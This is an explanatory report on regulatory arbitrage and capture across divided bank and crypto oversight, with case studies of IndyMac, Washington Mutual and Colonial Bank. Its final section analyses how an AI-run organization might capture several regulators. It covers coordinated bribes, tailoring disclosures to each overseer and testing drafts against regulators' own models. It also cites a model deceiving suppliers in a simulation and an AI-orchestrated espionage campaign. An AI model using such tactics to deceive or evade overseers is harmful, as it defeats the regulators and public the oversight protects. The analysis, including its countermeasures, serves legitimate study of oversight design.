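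In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell (2013) studied how regulation at home relates to banks' lending standards abroad, using the lending of 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but less strongly. The pattern was strongest among banks with less effective supervisors at home, which suggests that a government can limit the problem by supervising its banks' foreign business properly.

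Andrew Karolyi and Alvaro Taboada (2015) reached a more benign conclusion in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*. They studied 916 cross-border takeovers announced between 1995 and 2012 and more than 7,000 domestic ones. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than those of the banks they bought, as one would expect if they wanted lighter rules. But the combined value of buyer and target rose more on announcement when the buyer came from a stricter country. Karolyi and Taboada think investors expected a well-regulated buyer to run the target better.

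Share prices measure investors' gains, which may come at the expense of the deposit insurer. For example, a takeover could raise a bank's share price by letting it take more risk with insured deposits. The result is therefore better evidence against the claim that these deals destroy value than against the claim that they shift losses onto the public.

The foreign studies also apply only partly to charter switching. A bank that lends abroad keeps its home supervisor, and the foreign authority may gain oversight of only a branch or a subsidiary. An American bank that changes its charter moves its whole business to a new supervisor.

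### Limits on switching by troubled banks

American supervisors share a legal system and can refuse each other's problem banks, whereas countries can do little to stop each other from offering lighter rules. In 2009 the American supervisors agreed that banks should switch supervisors only for legitimate business reasons. If a bank's current supervisor had rated it 3 or worse, or planned to, the new supervisor was expected to consult the FDIC before accepting it, and also the Federal Reserve if the bank had a parent company.

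Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act turned part of this into law. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains that a bank generally can't convert while it is under a formal enforcement order, such as a cease and desist order, over a significant supervisory matter. The ban also covers a memorandum of understanding, which is a bank's agreement with its supervisor to correct a problem. A state bank that wants a national charter faces the same ban if it is under a final enforcement action by a state attorney general.

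The law allows exceptions under certain conditions, one of which is that the supervisor that issued the order doesn't object. The bank must also send its application to both its current and its prospective federal supervisor when it files, so the current supervisor can no longer find out only after the bank has moved.

Since Section 612 took effect, a bank under an order can switch supervisors only if the new supervisor approves and the old one does not object.

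Section 612's ban begins only once a supervisor has acted. A bank rated 2 whose examiners have just found serious problems may have weeks or months to switch before they issue an order. The 2009 statement covers planned downgrades, but it calls for supervisors to consult and use their judgement, whereas the statute forbids the conversion. Most banks that switch are rated 1 or 2, and Rezende found too many failures among those banks. Section 612 would not have stopped most of them from switching.

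Rezende's data end in 2012, too early to test the law. A good test would check whether conversions by banks under enforcement orders nearly disappear, though that would show only that supervisors obey the statute. More importantly, it would check whether banks start converting just before an order arrives, which would mean the law had made them switch earlier without stopping them. So few banks switched after the crisis that either result would be hard to separate from the effect of the general improvement in banks' health.

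The number of conversions that section 612 blocks also depends on how often supervisors take formal action. If examiners issue fewer orders and memoranda under the narrower standards of August 2026, the law will block fewer conversions, even though Congress has not amended it.

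## Case records of divided financial oversight

Statistics can show that banks tend to get better ratings after they switch supervisors, but not what a supervisor told a bank that was thinking of moving, or how the supervisor responded when another agency asked to see the bank's loans. Official inquiries can sometimes uncover these details. For *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed emails and examination files and conducted more than two dozen interviews with regulators and bankers.

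Inquiries usually follow failures, so case records tend to miss banks that cleaned up their lending because they feared a second examiner. Even when a bank fails, an inspector general, who audits an agency from within, must review the bank's supervision only if the deposit insurance fund suffers a "material" loss. Congress raised that threshold from $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater, to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2010).

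Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks would fail under one supervisor and 8 would fail under two. Inspectors of the divided system would write eight reports, each about a bank that two supervisors had failed to save, and would write nothing about the 12 failures that the second supervisor had prevented. Case records are therefore more useful for showing how divided oversight breaks down than for showing how often it works, which they can't do.

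### A supervisor that wanted large banks

Several of the best-documented cases involve the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Congress created it in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to supervise thrifts, which are savings banks that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. Fees from the institutions it supervised funded the OTS, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12% to 15% of those fees.

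In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved from two federal supervisors to one, the OTS, through a single application. Its bank left the OCC by exchanging its national charter for a thrift charter. Its parent company left the Federal Reserve's supervision because the OTS also supervised the owners of thrifts. Countrywide executives later told the *Washington Post* that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator.

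Countrywide came close to collapse that August, and Bank of America bought it the following year. It had made most of its bad loans under its previous supervisors, so the switch came too late to explain them. The case is better evidence that an agency promised gentler treatment to attract a bank than that this treatment ruined the bank. Thrifts would also have suffered from falling house prices under any supervisor, so the number of failures under the OTS exaggerates how much worse it was than other agencies.

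The OTS also oversaw AIG, an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets, because AIG owned a small savings bank. State regulators supervised AIG's American insurance companies. A separate unit, AIG Financial Products, had sold credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a loan or bond defaults. Losses on swaps tied to mortgages helped push AIG into a federal rescue that began with an $85 billion loan in September 2008. In March 2009, Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, told Congress that his agency had authority over the unit but did not recognise the danger in time.

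AIG had dozens of regulators, but this gave little protection because they had divided the work by task, and only one American agency had the job of examining the swaps. That agency was built to examine home lenders and was poorly equipped to judge swaps, so nothing suggests that AIG had to win over any regulator.

### Eighteen million dollars at IndyMac

At IndyMac, a California thrift, an OTS official helped keep a second regulator from getting involved. To count as "well capitalized", a thrift needed capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If it lost this status, it needed a waiver from the FDIC to accept brokered deposits, large sums that dealers place with whichever bank offers the best terms.

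In May 2008 IndyMac was preparing its report for the quarter that had ended on March 31, which was going to show it below 10%. Its holding company had just put in $50 million of new capital. On May 9, according to *Audit finds OTS helped banks cook their books*, IndyMac's chief executive, Michael Perry, asked the agency's western region director, Darrel Dochow, whether $18 million of this could count as if it had arrived in the earlier quarter. Dochow authorized it.

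The sum was tiny for a thrift with about $32 billion in assets, but it kept IndyMac above the threshold, so it did not have to ask the FDIC for a waiver. The OTS did not lower IndyMac's rating far enough for the FDIC to act on its own until July 1, according to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*. IndyMac failed ten days later, using up 24% of the deposit insurance fund.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) covers IndyMac and five other thrifts that had backdated capital. At one of the five, the second most senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had told the regional office to have the thrift backdate the contribution. At another, the OTS objected beforehand, but the thrift went ahead and the OTS let the entry stand. The OTS learned of the other three cases afterwards and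 made only one of those thrifts correct its accounts, although in one case the deadline for amending them had passed.

The backdating came to light because several bodies could read the same papers. IndyMac's auditor had written a note of a telephone call with Perry and Dochow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed the auditor's papers after the failure, and the FDIC's inspector general passed the note to the Treasury's inspector general. Overlapping oversight exposed the favour, but too late to help the insurance fund.

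The inspector general's report does not allege a bribe. Dochow may have done the favour without getting anything in return, because he believed the thrift could still recover if the $18 million gave it more time.

### The FDIC and Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, was the largest American bank ever to fail. The OTS was its main supervisor, and the FDIC insured its deposits. The FDIC also confidentially graded the risk that each large bank posed to the insurance fund, from A (low) to E (serious). *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, 2010) compares these grades with the OTS's CAMELS ratings.

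| Date | FDIC risk grade | OTS rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 |
| June 2008 | E | 3 |

Every year from 2005 to 2008, the FDIC asked to send in its own examiners. In 2005 the OTS agreed but kept them away from an affiliate that made subprime loans. In 2006 it refused, then gave in after about two months and let the one FDIC examiner already assigned to the bank work on site. In 2007 it let more examiners in but would not let them read the files on home loans, which worried the FDIC. In 2008 it complained that nine examiners were too many.

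An agreement between the agencies gave the OTS much of the control over the FDIC's access to banks. The FDIC generally had to show that a bank was at heightened risk to get access, but it needed access to find out how risky the bank was. A rating of 3 or worse would have been enough, but the OTS set the rating. InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reports that OTS director John Reich called Washington Mutual his "biggest constituent" when preparing for a meeting with its chief executive.

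The OTS rating also determined most of what the FDIC could charge for insurance. From 2003 to 2006, Washington Mutual paid no premiums, because the law barred the FDIC from charging well-rated banks while the insurance fund was full. From 2007 to mid-2008, the FDIC assessed the bank about $216 million but collected $51 million, because Congress had given a credit to banks that had paid into the fund in earlier years.

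The FDIC was slower to act than its grades suggest. It never disputed the rating of 2, because borrowers were still paying and the bank was still reporting profits. It started to argue for a 4 only in May 2008, after a new model showed that the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. The dispute with the OTS lasted all summer. On September 10 the FDIC told the bank's new chief executive directly that it intended to assign a 4, and the OTS gave way on September 18, a week before the bank failed.

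The FDIC could have taken enforcement action without the OTS's agreement. To do so, it normally had to recommend the action formally, wait 60 days and then win a vote of its own board, on which the OTS director sat. FDIC officials decided that persuasion would be easier.

Washington Mutual therefore had two overseers but got little of the protection the models predict. The FDIC had a strong motive to disagree with the OTS, since its insurance fund would pay if the bank failed, but it depended on the OTS for evidence and for most of its power to act. Both agencies also judged the bank's health mainly by losses that had already happened. Better access might have started the dispute earlier, but it is hard to know how much earlier, because the FDIC still thought a rating of 2 was justified as late as 2007.

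The FDIC arranged a sale of WaMu to JPMorgan Chase that cost the insurance fund nothing. Because there was no material loss, the law didn't require a review, but the inspectors general carried one out anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reported at the time that the inspectors general's and the Senate's findings strengthened the case for closing the OTS. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the agency, and in July 2011 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve took over its work.

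### Colonial Bank's three switches

Colonial Bank of Alabama came under each of the three surviving federal bank supervisors in turn. It moved from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve in 1997, to the OCC in 2003, and back to the FDIC in June 2008. It failed fourteen months later with $25 billion in assets, costing the insurance fund an estimated $3.8 billion.

FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010) gives the sequence of events.

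| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2008 | The OCC keeps Colonial's overall rating at 2 but lowers its score for asset quality to 3 |
| March 2008 | The OCC finds unsafe practices in the unit that finances mortgage companies, and starts work on a cease and desist order |
| June 2008 | Colonial takes a state charter before the OCC can issue the order or lower the overall rating to 3 |
| September 2008 | The FDIC and Alabama's banking department lower the rating to 3 |
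| December 2008 | They sign a memorandum of understanding with Colonial |
| June 2009 | They lower the rating to 4 and issue a cease and desist order |
| August 2009 | Alabama closes the bank |

The OCC told the inspectors that Colonial's managers had become argumentative when they heard the OCC's findings, and had applied for a new charter without its knowledge. Alabama approved the application. The FDIC, which already insured Colonial's deposits and was about to become its federal supervisor, had no say in the decision.

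The OCC thought the switch had delayed action. The inspector general concluded that, broadly, it had not caused significant delay, because the FDIC and Alabama met the OCC promptly, started a continuous examination and followed up on the OCC's concerns. But this inspector general works within the FDIC, and the table shows that Colonial went a year without the kind of formal order the OCC had already drafted.

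The new supervisors were also easier to satisfy about the mortgage unit, which had worried the OCC most. In July 2008 the FDIC reviewed the unit and found its risk management acceptable and largely improving. It did not check the age of the loans in one of the unit's accounts, although the OCC had warned about old loans. The FDIC later put the losses from the unit at about $1.7 billion, much of it connected with a fraud involving Colonial's largest mortgage customer. It is uncertain whether the OCC would have uncovered the fraud, since it had reviewed the unit three times between 2005 and 2007 without doing so.

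Colonial was probably beyond saving by June 2008. A faster order might have reduced the cost of its failure, but the property loans that did much of the damage were already on its books. The supervisors' 2009 statement on conversions and section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act came too late for Colonial. Even section 612 might not have stopped Colonial from converting, because the OCC had drafted its order but not issued it.

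### New York and Standard Chartered

A regulator that can investigate and punish on its own authority is much harder to hold back than the FDIC was at Washington Mutual. On August 6, 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered, a British bank with a New York branch, of hiding about 60,000 transactions worth $250 billion for Iranian clients. The department threatened to revoke the branch's operating licence.

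The Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Manhattan district attorney had been investigating Standard Chartered since the bank approached the authorities in 2010, but none had brought a case. New York's financial regulator, less than a year old, acted without waiting for them. Standard Chartered replied that almost all the transactions had been lawful and that those that broke the rules totaled less than $14 million. Eight days later it agreed to pay New York $340 million. The other agencies settled with the bank in December for $327 million.

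A bank that had persuaded the federal agencies to settle quietly would still have had to deal with New York's department. The department also had reason to act separately, since it was new, needed to build a reputation and could bring money into the state's treasury. These incentives resemble those in Laffont and Meleu's model, where rewards for a lone honest report kept the engineer and the accountant honest.

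There is no evidence, however, that the federal agencies were captured, and they may have been building their cases more slowly. A threat to a bank's licence can also make it pay whether or not it is guilty, because losing access to dollar payments could cost it far more than any settlement. Later events suggest New York had not been too harsh. In 2019 Standard Chartered paid American and British authorities $1.1 billion over further sanctions violations and weak controls on money laundering.

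### One licence for the whole European Union

Under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a crypto exchange or similar business needs a licence from only one member state's authority to serve customers in all 27. Firms that already operated under national rules had until mid-2026, or earlier in some countries, to get a MiCA licence.

Even very careful regulators would let some bad applicants through under such a rule. Suppose each of the 27 authorities has a 2% chance of licensing a firm it ought to refuse, and these chances are independent. If such a firm applied to all of them, there would be a 42% chance that at least one would license it. In practice, firms don't apply 27 times, but they can find out which authority is likely to be quick or lenient and apply there first.

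In April 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities, was worried enough to begin reviewing how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one firm, which ESMA never named. Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations* explains that the review was partly meant to encourage consistent supervision across the Union. ESMA published the results on July 10.

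The reviewers found that Malta had granted the licence while several material issues remained unresolved, and questioned whether it had been thorough enough, according to Mondaq's *ESMA sharpens MiCA implementation*. CryptoRank's *EU regulator flags Malta's MiCA license* quotes a passage in which they judged Malta's later supervision of the firm largely appropriate, but said it could have considered some of the measures before granting the licence. The timing matters because the licence opens every national market, so the firm can be serving customers in 26 other countries before its home regulator deals with the problems.

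Other parts of the review were favourable. PwC's *Malta sets the standard* (2025) reports that Malta fully met ESMA's expectations on staffing and resources and largely met them on supervision. In its reply, the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that it was largely meeting expectations, and pointed out that Malta had regulated crypto-assets since 2018. The point about experience was fair, but the MFSA's summary put the favourable findings ahead of the criticism of the licence.

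In April 2025, Malta's anti-money-laundering authority fined Okcoin Europe, one of the four firms on Malta's register, $1.2 million over violations dating back to 2023, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta's MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025). The MFSA had licensed the firm, which trades as OKX, that January. The case shows that an agency with a different task can find fault with a firm that the licensing agency has approved, though the fine doesn't establish that OKX was the firm in ESMA's review.

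A review of one firm can't establish that Malta is more lenient than other countries, because ESMA did not test the others in the same way. It also gives little idea of how many firms chose Malta for its leniency rather than its experience.

Regulators in France, Italy and Austria called in September 2025 for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. In December the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto firms to ESMA. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the change before it can take effect. The MFSA has opposed it, arguing that it would add a layer of bureaucracy. Central supervision would stop firms from seeking a licence from the most lenient national regulator, but it would also leave them with only one supervisor to influence. Requiring both ESMA and the home authority to approve each licence would avoid both problems,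 but decisions would be slower and more good firms would be turned away.

### Charters in 2025 and 2026

American crypto firms have recently been moving from state to national charters. In December 2025 the OCC gave three state-chartered trust companies, BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, conditional approval to become national trust banks. Such banks mainly hold assets for customers and generally don't take insured deposits. A national charter offers a firm one supervisor and one set of rules nationwide.

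The motive for such a move can be hard to infer, as the Paxos case shows. In August 2025 its New York supervisor fined it $26.5 million over weak controls connected with its former partner, the crypto exchange Binance. Within days, Paxos applied to convert to a national charter. But it had first sought one in 2020, so the fine can't be the whole explanation.

Much of a national charter's value comes from preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. According to *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026), critics say the OCC is reviving a broad view of preemption that Congress curtailed after the financial crisis. By contrast, John Dugan, a former head of the OCC, warns in *The national bank charter is under assault across the country* (Dugan, 2026) that states are testing how far federal rules can override their laws, and that the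 dual banking system could begin to crumble if they succeed.

In September 2026 the FDIC proposed giving state banks much the same protection. A state's laws would apply to a bank chartered in another state only as far as they apply to an out-of-state national bank. Where federal law shields the national bank from those laws, the state bank would follow the law of its home state, even if it had no branch where its customers lived. The FDIC had proposed a rule on the same question in 2005, after receiving a petition. Comments on the 2026 proposal were due by November 23.

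In the investment newsletter article *The FDIC Just Closed a 30-Year Gap in Interstate Banking*, Gayed (2026) expects the FDIC's rule to make state charters more attractive, because state-chartered banks would keep their cheaper supervision and lose their main legal disadvantage. The FDIC estimates that banks would save about $77 million a year in compliance costs. Courts may not accept the FDIC's reading of the law, which is already in dispute in lawsuits such as the one banking trade associations brought against Illinois over card fees.

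The proposal looks like competition in laxity, with the promoters of each charter offering banks more freedom from the laws of the states where they do business. But the FDIC, unlike the OCC, has little money at stake when a bank changes its charter. It may simply want equal treatment for the banks it supervises, which would also reduce one incentive to switch.

The larger effect would be to weaken oversight by the states where a bank's customers live. A bank could choose a home state partly for its laws and operate under those laws across the country. Banks have been able to do this with interest rates for decades. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that national banks could charge out-of-state customers the rates allowed in the bank's home state. South Dakota then lifted its limits, and Citibank moved its credit card business there.

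### Regulators who answer to one president

Separate agencies protect less against capture if one person can dismiss all their heads. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had supported the independence of such agencies. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

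The ruling changed less for bank supervisors than for the Federal Trade Commission. Presidents could already remove the head of the OCC, and no statute expressly protected the FDIC's directors, although by custom they had some independence. The FDIC's board also includes the head of the OCC and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whom the president can also remove. A bank that wants the OCC and the FDIC to drop a matter may therefore do better to lobby the White House than to approach each agency.

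The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her post while she fights her dismissal. President Trump had declared her removed over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, which she denies. The Court ruled on the narrow ground that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as an exception, perhaps the only one, which the Court based on a long tradition of independence for national banks.

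That tradition concerns monetary policy, but the Federal Reserve also supervises banks. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the rulings leave open how far its officials may exercise executive power while protected from dismissal. Ordering a bank to raise capital looks more like executive power than setting interest rates does. An executive order of February 2025 had already made this distinction, exempting the Federal Reserve's monetary policy from White House review but not its bank supervision. Supervision, the Federal Reserve function that matters most for preventing capture, may therefore have the weakest claim to independence.

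Agencies with a common superior can still disagree. President George W. Bush appointed both Reich at the OTS and Sheila Bair at the FDIC, and their agencies spent the summer of 2008 fighting over Washington Mutual. Their interests differed because the FDIC's insurance fund would have to pay if the bank, which the OTS supervised, failed. A president free to dismiss both regulators could have ended the dispute quickly, either by making the OTS open the loan files or by telling the FDIC to stop asking for them. The power to dismiss regulators can therefore be used to end an industry's control of one agency or to extend that control to several.

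Agencies can also change policy together without any threat of dismissal. In 2025, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC each announced a narrower approach to supervision, even though the Fed's governors were legally protected from removal. Presidents choose who fills vacancies at all three, so they can gradually align the agencies' policies.

State regulators answer to governors and legislatures, and the president can't dismiss them. A state bank's examinations therefore still alternate between federal and state officials, who answer to different superiors, although the state officials may be more lenient. A bank that switches to a national charter loses this alternation.

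## Whether one AI-run organization could capture several overseers at once

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including how to deal with its overseers. No such organization is known to have captured even one regulator. The worry that one could capture several is an inference. AI systems have separately done some of the things that coordinated capture would require, mostly for human employers, and bargaining theory suggests that a briber who coordinates several side deals can pay far less than one who doesn't.

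AI systems have at least dealt with government agencies. In 2026, a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the first action by a new White House task force on AI, which has told AI companies to report such incidents (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). However, submitting applications to an agency is much less than winning over the officials who review them.

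To capture several overseers at once, an organization would have to approach each one, know what each had seen and decided, make promises they believed, and keep the arrangement secret. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

### Approaching each overseer

With AI, it takes less labor to run many operations at once. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Persuading an official is a different task from breaking into a computer, but the case shows that a few people can direct AI agents against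 many institutions at once.

Experiments give mixed evidence about whether AI would be more persuasive if it tailored its approach to each official. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its position were 81% higher than when people debated a human. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personal tailoring made little difference. Training and instructions mattered more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

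Both experiments tested members of the public on political questions, and no participant's job depended on the answer. A bank examiner can check claims against files and may have to explain a changed rating to a superior. Inaccurate arguments should therefore be less persuasive to regulators, at least when regulators have the time and evidence to check them.

Mass comment campaigns are the closest thing to a field test, although people ran all the ones described here. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. Klink is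 a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

Whether AI wrote the comments is disputed. The *Los Angeles Times* reported, in an investigation that Government Technology also carried, that an AI-powered platform had generated them. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers it to clients. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators asked for an official investigation.

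It is also unclear how many comments were fake. The agency's staff contacted 172 of the people named on them, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing about their letters could be from about 15% to 95%. Klink credited the campaign with "turning the tide", but he did so in a sponsored article about his own work. The vote was so close that one member changing sides would have produced a tie, so the comments could have mattered without persuading many people.

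Similar campaigns have reached other public bodies. Takemura reports that county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules in a campaign run by another firm, Speak4. Planning Magazine describes an AI-powered service in Britain that can send a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. These cases show that the same methods work on many agencies, but none involved one organization influencing several overseers of the same firm. Comments are also public, so they can't be used to make the private offers that most models of capture assume.

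### Knowing what each overseer has seen

A company that faces several regulators knows what it has told each of them, while each regulator may know only what it was told itself. In a large company, however, that knowledge is usually spread among lawyers, engineers and lobbyists who don't read each other's files. An AI-run organization could give every agent that talks to a regulator a record of every earlier conversation. It could notice, for example, that one agency had asked about an accident and another hadn't, and tailor its answers to each.

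This is an inference from what AI systems can do with documents, and no experiment has tested it on regulators. Even with a perfect memory, the organization would know what questions an agency had asked but not what its staff concluded, unless somebody told it. To use pivotal bribes, it would also have to know how each overseer voted. A regulator can therefore remove much of the advantage by keeping its draft findings and internal votes confidential.

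Regulators can use the same tool to compare what the organization has told each of them. Software can search thousands of pages for conflicting accounts of the same event, which would take human staff weeks. The agencies could pool only the organization's submissions and a list of its contacts with officials, and keep their conclusions separate so that each examiner remains uncertain about what the others have found. In Laffont and Martimort's theory, that uncertainty makes separate regulators cheaper to keep honest.

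### Promises and payments

An AI-run organization may be able to persuade overseers with words alone, but to bribe them it would need a bank account or other assets, and in most places a person or company with a legal right to use them. Payments leave records with banks and tax authorities, and those records don't depend on the organization's honesty. Paying in cryptocurrency might avoid the banks, but the official would still have to spend the money.

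Many companies can reward a helpful official with a well-paid job, and the official can see former colleagues who have taken one. An AI-run organization with few human employees would have fewer such jobs to offer. It could still hire officials as consultants, fund their next employer or direct business to their relatives, although these favours would also leave evidence.

Officials would then have to believe the promise. In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, published results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business. To get lower prices, the model promised suppliers exclusivity while buying from others. Overseers would have trouble believing a briber that behaved this way once they compared what it had told them. But until then it could exploit them, for instance by telling each overseer that the others had already agreed.

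### Keeping the arrangement secret

A bribery scheme run by AI might need fewer people to keep quiet. If each insider who knows about the bribes has an independent 5% chance of reporting them, cutting the number of insiders from ten to two lowers the risk of exposure from about 40% to about 10%. The officials who are offered bribes can still report them, but replacing the company's staff with AI removes many of the kind of people who have exposed corporate crimes in the past. An AI system might itself refuse to take part or report the plan, but a regulator could hardly rely on that.

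AI systems also leave records that people don't. Two executives can agree on a bribe during a walk, but AI agents usually coordinate through stored messages, and the company supplying the model may keep copies. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it could examine how customers were using Claude. An organization running its own model on its own computers would have no supplier watching it.

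The records help only if somebody outside the organization can get them before it changes or deletes them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight "begins too late" without independent verification and records made at the time. A regulator could require an AI-run organization to send a copy of each agent's messages to an outside archive as the agent writes them. Several regulators with access to the same archive could then check the organization's conduct towards all of them. But if a single operator ran the archive, the organization would need to win over only that operator to hide what it had done.

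AI can also help officials recognise repeated approaches. In Southern California, staff noticed that several messages supposedly from different people came from the same CiviClick email address. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency wrote. Those mistakes were easy to spot, but a better campaign would vary its wording and addresses, and agencies might find it only by comparing messages with each other.

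### Overseers that use the same model

The risk on the overseers' side may be easier to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. If several regulators use the same AI model to read a firm's reports, one misleading report could get past all of them.

Studies suggest that using different models would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce such agreement a third of the time, since each question had four possible answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

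*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A regulator that used AI to assess an AI-run organization could therefore be too generous if the two relied on similar models.

We can't infer from these figures how often two regulators would miss the same problem. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the rate at which models agree when both are wrong, which differs from the chance that one is wrong when the other is. The questions were also unlike supervisory work, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The studies do establish that two models from different companies don't give independent opinions.

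A firm could exploit errors that the regulators' models share by testing draft reports on copies of those models. Suppose it writes 20 drafts, and each has a 10% chance of hiding a problem from a given model. The table gives the firm's chance of getting past two regulators who rely entirely on their models.

| Regulators' models | Firm may send each a different draft | Both must receive the same draft |
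|---|---|---|
| Same model | 88% | 88% |
| Two models with independent errors | 77% | 18% |

If the two regulators use different models and require identical documents, the firm's chance of success falls from 88% to 18%, although correlated errors would put the real figure somewhere in between. Using different models achieves little unless the regulators also compare what they receive, and requiring identical documents achieves nothing if both regulators use the same model. A human examiner who visits the firm and looks at something other than its reports would reduce the firm's chance further.

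Regulators have started using these tools. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff, including scientific reviewers and investigators, and said it was already using the tool to identify priorities for inspection. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. Such offers make agencies more likely to share a vendor, but there is little public information on how much weight examiners give to a model's answers.

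The problem is more awkward when the vendor is also the regulated firm. An agency that uses a company's model to help judge that company depends on the company for part of its evidence, much as the FDIC depended on another agency for access to Washington Mutual's files. The agency could use a competitor's model instead, but the competitor would have its own interest in the result.

### Private regulators for AI companies

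In a 2019 paper, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set targets for AI safety and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, which might encourage them to develop better tests than a government agency could. But companies would choose their own overseers, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform there.

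*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how governments should pay such regulators. A regulator can invest in good tests or save the money and detect nothing. AI companies see which it chose, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Some companies always do so, some never do, and some do so only when the regulator has good tests.

Suppose that good tests cost a regulator 1 per company and catch unsafe conduct 80% of the time. The government offers a bounty of 5 for each unsafe company caught. If companies ignored the tests, a regulator that invested in them would make 0.8 × 5 − 1, or 3, per company. But companies that expect good tests will behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and loses 1. It therefore stops investing, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

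Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", meaning that regulators always get paid unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a regular fee of 2, a regulator with good tests nets 1 while its companies behave safely. A regulator without them keeps the whole fee unless the government discovers its failure. If the chance of discovery is q, its expected income is 2(1 − q), so good tests pay only when q is above one half. With a fee of 4, they pay when q is above one quarter.

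Paying agencies according to the violations they find can fail when firms adjust to how hard inspectors are trying. Vigilant incentives avoid this problem, but they require a government that can discover what the private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to keep a strong capacity to monitor the industry. They also advise against making the payments too generous unless the risks to the public are large, because strict regulators can slow harmless work.

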